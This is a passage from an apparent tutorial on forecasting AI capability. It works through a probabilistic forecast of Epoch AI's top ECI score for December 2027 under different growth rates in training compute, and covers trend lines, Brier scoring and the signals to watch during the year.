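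The forecasts that assumed the best set-up were 6 points too high on software and 16 too low on cybersecurity. The RE-Bench forecast was far too low, but it made no allowance for a better set-up. Its central estimate for reaching a score of 1 was December 2026, about a year late. The 95% interval contained the right date, but it was so wide, from August 2025 to May 2033, that this is little evidence of accuracy. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, using their own judgement, did about as well as the formula on software and cybersecurity and much better on RE-Bench.

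The researchers had warned that their data came almost entirely from models made before reasoning training. That could explain the two low forecasts, but not the high one.

They also expected the best set-up to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page listed the best score as 83%. It listed Opus 4.5 at 77%, four points lower than Anthropic had reported. Whether a forecast of a benchmark score is right can therefore depend on whose measurement is used.

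### The outcome and the baseline

The worked example below is a forecast of the highest ECI score that Epoch AI lists on 5 December 2027 for a model the public can use, at any level of reasoning effort. The ECI is a good choice because record scores have followed a fairly straight line since late 2024. But Epoch AI may change the two models that fix the scale, so the question should include a rule for converting scores from a later version to today's scale, using models that appear in both versions.

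Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from 1 September 2026, rises 14 points a year and reaches 168.8 in the first week of December. The 90% interval for the next record-setting model runs from 165.2 to 175.0. Extending the line and both edges of the interval for another year gives a central forecast of 183 and a range of roughly 178 to 192.

The range of this simple trend forecast accounts for noisy scores, uncertainty in the slope, and the usual scatter of models around the line, but not for a change in the pace of progress during the year.

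The most recent record in the fit was from June, so two later models provide a small test of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, almost exactly on the line. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, six points above the line and just outside the 90% interval. All 13 models in the fit were within about two points of the line.

Some of that gap comes from a shift in the scale. By November, GPT-6 Astra's score had risen to 169, and Claude Opus 4.5's had risen from 150 to 152. Epoch AI puts the average effect of its new scoring method at about one point. It also cautions that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

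The forecaster has to decide whether to start from the line, which is at about 170 after adding a point for the change of method, or from the record of 174. The next models will fall back towards the line if Fable 5.2 was a lucky result, but not if it marks a lasting change. The example starts from 172 with a standard deviation of 2, so both possibilities are well within the range.

### What a tenfold increase adds

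Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows fourfold and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 12-fold, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows tenfold instead, effective compute grows by a further factor of 2.5, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. Dividing 0.40 by 1.08 gives 0.37 years, so the extra compute is worth about four and a half months of normal progress.

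If methods improve tenfold a year, a normal year's progress is log₁₀(40), or 1.60, and the same extra compute provides only three months of progress. The faster methods improve, the less time a developer saves by buying more compute.

| Yearly gain from methods | Compute does not grow | Compute grows tenfold | ECI points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | −6.7 months (−7.8 points) | +4.4 months (+5.2 points) | 13 |
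| 10× | −4.5 months (−5.3 points) | +3.0 months (+3.5 points) | 8.7 |

The points in this table assume the recent pace of 14 points a year. On the old trend of 6 points a year, a tenfold increase in compute was worth only about 5 points if methods improved threefold. The pace has more than doubled since then, and if RL and better methods were responsible, a tenfold increase may still be worth about 5 points. The example uses 9 points for a tenfold increase, with a standard deviation of 3. A year of flat compute would then bring 5.4 points less than a normal year, and a year of tenfold growth would bring 3.6 more.

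An extra 3.6 ECI points would let a model complete tasks that are about 65% longer, according to Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting points into time horizons.

Additional compute counts toward the forecast only if it goes into a model released before the deadline. A developer that starts a huge pretraining run in September 2027 will probably still be training or testing the model in December.

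Longer reasoning could make up for some missing training compute, but capacity for running models may grow more slowly too. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that moving from Nvidia's H200 chip to its GB300 raised each chip's capacity for running agents eightfold. The next step, to Vera Rubin, should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

### Pace, experiments and release dates

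The largest uncertainty is how fast AI improves when compute grows normally. The example assigns a 20% chance to 7 points a year, 45% to 14 and 35% to 21. The slow pace is close to the old trend and could return if developers can no longer increase RL compute quickly. The fast pace is 1.5 times the recent one. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.4 times using all developers' models and 1.9 times using only Anthropic's.

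According to Bot Mutiny, METR has two possible explanations for that difference. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first would be a reason to put less weight on the fast pace.

Keeping the three rates separate avoids the mistake Todd made when he forecast a number halfway between two trends.

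Researchers can also use extra compute to run experiments that improve methods. If this raised the yearly gain from better methods from threefold to fourfold, effective compute would grow by a further log₁₀(4/3), or 0.125, orders of magnitude. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that would add 1.1 points. The example leaves this gain out because most of it would probably arrive after the year is over, as researchers have to find the improvements before they can train a model with them.

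Release dates matter more. If progress continued at its recent pace but developers held back their best models for three months longer than they do now, the public record at the deadline would be 3.5 points lower. This would cancel almost all the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute.

The result also depends partly on whether a release falls just before or just after the deadline. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since February 2024 a model has typically kept the top ECI score for about seven weeks, and seven weeks of progress adds 1.9 points. In the example, release timing has a standard deviation of 2 points, and so does error in the score itself.

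If these errors are independent, their variances add. Standard deviations of 2 points each for the starting level, release timing and measurement combine to √(4 + 4 + 4), or about 3.5 points. Uncertainty about the value of compute raises this to 3.7 points if compute grows tenfold and 3.9 if it doesn't grow.

### Probabilities for three amounts of compute

Everything so far fits into one formula:

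score = 172 + pace + 9 × log₁₀(growth in compute / 4) + error

With tenfold compute and a pace of 14 points, the expected score is 172 + 14 + 3.6, or 189.6. Given a standard deviation of 3.7, the chance of reaching 190 is 46%. The chance is 2% at the slow pace and 96% at the fast one. Weighting these three chances by the probability of each pace gives an overall chance of 55%.

The formula doesn't account for a break in the trend, so the example gives the formula's forecast only 80% of the total probability. It assigns 10% to a slowdown that keeps the best public score below 180 and 10% to a jump that takes it above 195. The chance of reaching 190 with tenfold compute is then 0.8 × 55% + 10%, or 54%.

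| Growth in training compute | Median score | At least 180 | At least 185 | At least 190 | At least 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 58% | 36% | 18% | 11% |
| 4× (on trend) | 187 | 79% | 60% | 37% | 18% |
| 10× | 191 | 86% | 74% | 54% | 31% |

If compute grows tenfold over the year, the median is about 4 points higher than in a normal year. With compute on trend, the middle half of the distribution still runs from 181 to 193, so someone who knew next year's compute exactly would be very unsure of the result. The benefit of extra compute is easier to see in the chance of a very high score (at least 195), which rises from 18% to 31%.

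A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute will grow can weight the rows by their probability. With a 15% chance of no growth, a 75% chance of fourfold growth and a 10% chance of tenfold growth, the overall chance of reaching 190 is 36%.

The weights on the three rates of progress are judgements, and they affect the forecast about as much as compute does. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from the fast rate to the middle one lowers the chance of reaching 190 in a normal year from 37% to 26%. The example also treats the rate of progress and compute as unrelated. In practice, a developer may decide to train with ten times more compute because its small runs look unusually good. If so, the decision is a reason to expect a better model.

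### Breaks in the trend

A slowdown could come from an agreement between companies, new legislation or a serious incident. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Such support is far from a binding limit, so a 10% chance of a slowdown seems reasonable.

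A jump could come from a new training method, as it did with reasoning models in 2024, or from AI systems speeding up AI research. The probability of a jump is much more disputed. Someone convinced by Lifland and colleagues' forecasts should set it far above 10%. Raising it to 30%, and lowering the weight on the formula to 60%, increases the chance of reaching 190 in a normal year from 37% to 50%.

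Separate scenarios account for breaks in the trend better than a wider error term does. A wider error term would put most of the extra probability close to the old range, whereas a slowdown or a new method would probably take the score well outside it. With separate scenarios, the forecaster also knows what to watch for.

No version of this method shows which new abilities a better model will have. OpenAI did not know beforehand that a pretraining loss of about 0.76 would go with new results in mathematics, and it could not have learned this from an ECI of 190 either. Forecasting a particular ability requires a separate question and separate evidence. One option is to list 20 tasks that current models nearly always fail and forecast how many a model will complete within the year. Predicting the number is easier than guessing which ones, for the same reason that an average over many benchmarks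 is more predictable than a single test.

High scores are also becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI lists best scores of 97% on GPQA Diamond and 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score near 190 will therefore depend heavily on benchmarks that are new or don't exist yet, and may be a poor guide to how well models do everyday work. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate its jobs.

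### Trend lines and causal models

The central estimate in the example comes from a trend, and the adjustments come from a simple causal model that estimates progress from compute, methods and research effort. Some forecasters would rely almost entirely on one or the other.

Plain extrapolation needs only published scores and dates, makes few assumptions, and has done fairly well in back-tests. A causal model requires estimates of how fast methods improve and how much compute goes into training, and developers publish neither. Its errors can also compound, because the forecaster has to estimate each input and how the inputs combine.

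Choosing a trend still requires judgement. Several of the curves that Epoch AI tested on past scores predicted almost equally well, but two such curves can give very different forecasts for a year ahead.

A forecaster also can't use a trend alone to estimate what ten times more compute would do, because the data cover only the compute that developers actually used. The forecaster has to add a theory of how compute affects progress, even one as simple as the 9 points per tenfold increase used here.

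Causal reasoning can justify raising or lowering a forecast based on a trend. Todd raises the possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a strong result on long tasks might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that can't continue, which would be a reason to expect slower progress afterwards. METR ruled out this explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. A trend line fitted to the same scores would give the same forecast whether or not the explanation was correct.

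The main weakness of causal models is that their results depend heavily on inputs nobody can measure well. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the AI Futures Project's reading of METR's report implies 1.7. Multiplying a base rate of 14 points a year by the lowest and highest of these figures gives 16 and 24 points. The eight-point difference is more than twice the expected benefit of a tenfold increase in compute.

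A twelve-month forecast should rely mostly on the trend in past scores, because chips, contracts and research programmes already under way determine much of the coming year's progress. Causal arguments should count for more in a five-year forecast. By then developers will have reached limits that past scores don't reflect, such as how much of their compute they can move into training, or AI systems may have taken over much of the research.

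### Signals during the year

The forecaster should decide in advance which news will change the forecast, and in which direction. Otherwise they will be tempted to count every impressive release as evidence of acceleration and to dismiss every disappointing one.

| Signal | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Public records well above the trend line | Up |
| No new record for five or six months | Down |
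| Pretraining losses continue to fall at the pace of 2026 | Up, mostly for models released months later |
| Large new data centres open early | Up, if in time for a training run |
| Compute becomes more expensive to rent | Unclear |
| More models stay internal or go only to selected customers | Down for public models only |
| Leading companies accept a binding limit on training | Down sharply |

A few months without a new record is weak evidence that progress has slowed. The top score stayed at 162.5 from early June until September 2026, by which time it was about 2.5 points below the trend line. A single release, GPT-6 Astra, then brought it back to the line.

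Higher compute prices are an ambiguous sign of how fast AI will progress. Todd points out that prices should rise if methods improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, since each chip can then do more valuable work. But higher prices also mean that a developer with a fixed budget can buy less compute.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is a good source of evidence about AI's contribution to research. It estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That is a gain of 1.05 in log-odds, a scale that suits S-shaped curves, over seven months. At the same pace, the rate would reach about 84% by October 2027. A much lower rate by then would be a reason to put less weight on AI-driven acceleration.

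OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. Taken literally, this means that 70% of the compute with agents is as good as all of it without them, so having the agents is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute. That is small next to the 12-fold productivity gains Anthropic's staff reported, though neither number measures output. If the answer rose sharply in a later survey, that would suggest AI was starting to matter more to research than extra chips.

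A forecaster can use new scores to update the weights on the three rates of progress. Suppose compute grows normally and the record is 184 in June 2027. The slow, middle and fast rates give forecasts of 175.5, 179 and 182.5 after six months, each with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A score of 184 is about 2.5 times as likely under the fast rate as under the middle rate, and 17 times as likely as under the slow rate. Multiplying the original weights by these likelihoods and rescaling to total 100% gives 2% for the slow rate, 33% for the middle rate and 65% for the fast rate.

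### Scoring the forecast

At the end of the year, the forecaster can grade each probability with the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

Here *p* is the probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The forecaster should use the row of the table that matches how much compute grew. If developers don't disclose enough to tell, the weighted average of the rows is fairer.

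It helps to score a simple alternative as well. The plain trend forecast of 183, with a range of 178 to 192, implies only about a 10% chance of reaching 190, compared with 37% in the worked example with compute on trend. If the best score does reach 190, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.40 for the worked example and 0.81 for the plain trend. If it doesn't, the worked example gets 0.14 and the plain trend 0.01. The extra adjustments are worth making only if they give better Brier scores than the plain trend over many such questions.

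The forecaster should also record the predictions for compute, method progress and release delays separately. If the score is 195 after compute grew fourfold, the error is in the pace of progress or the value of compute. If it is 182 and a developer later reveals that it had a much better model all along, the error is in the release delay. Making a new forecast every three months will reveal such errors sooner, but forecasts for overlapping years share many of the same models, so four of them provide much less evidence than four separate years.
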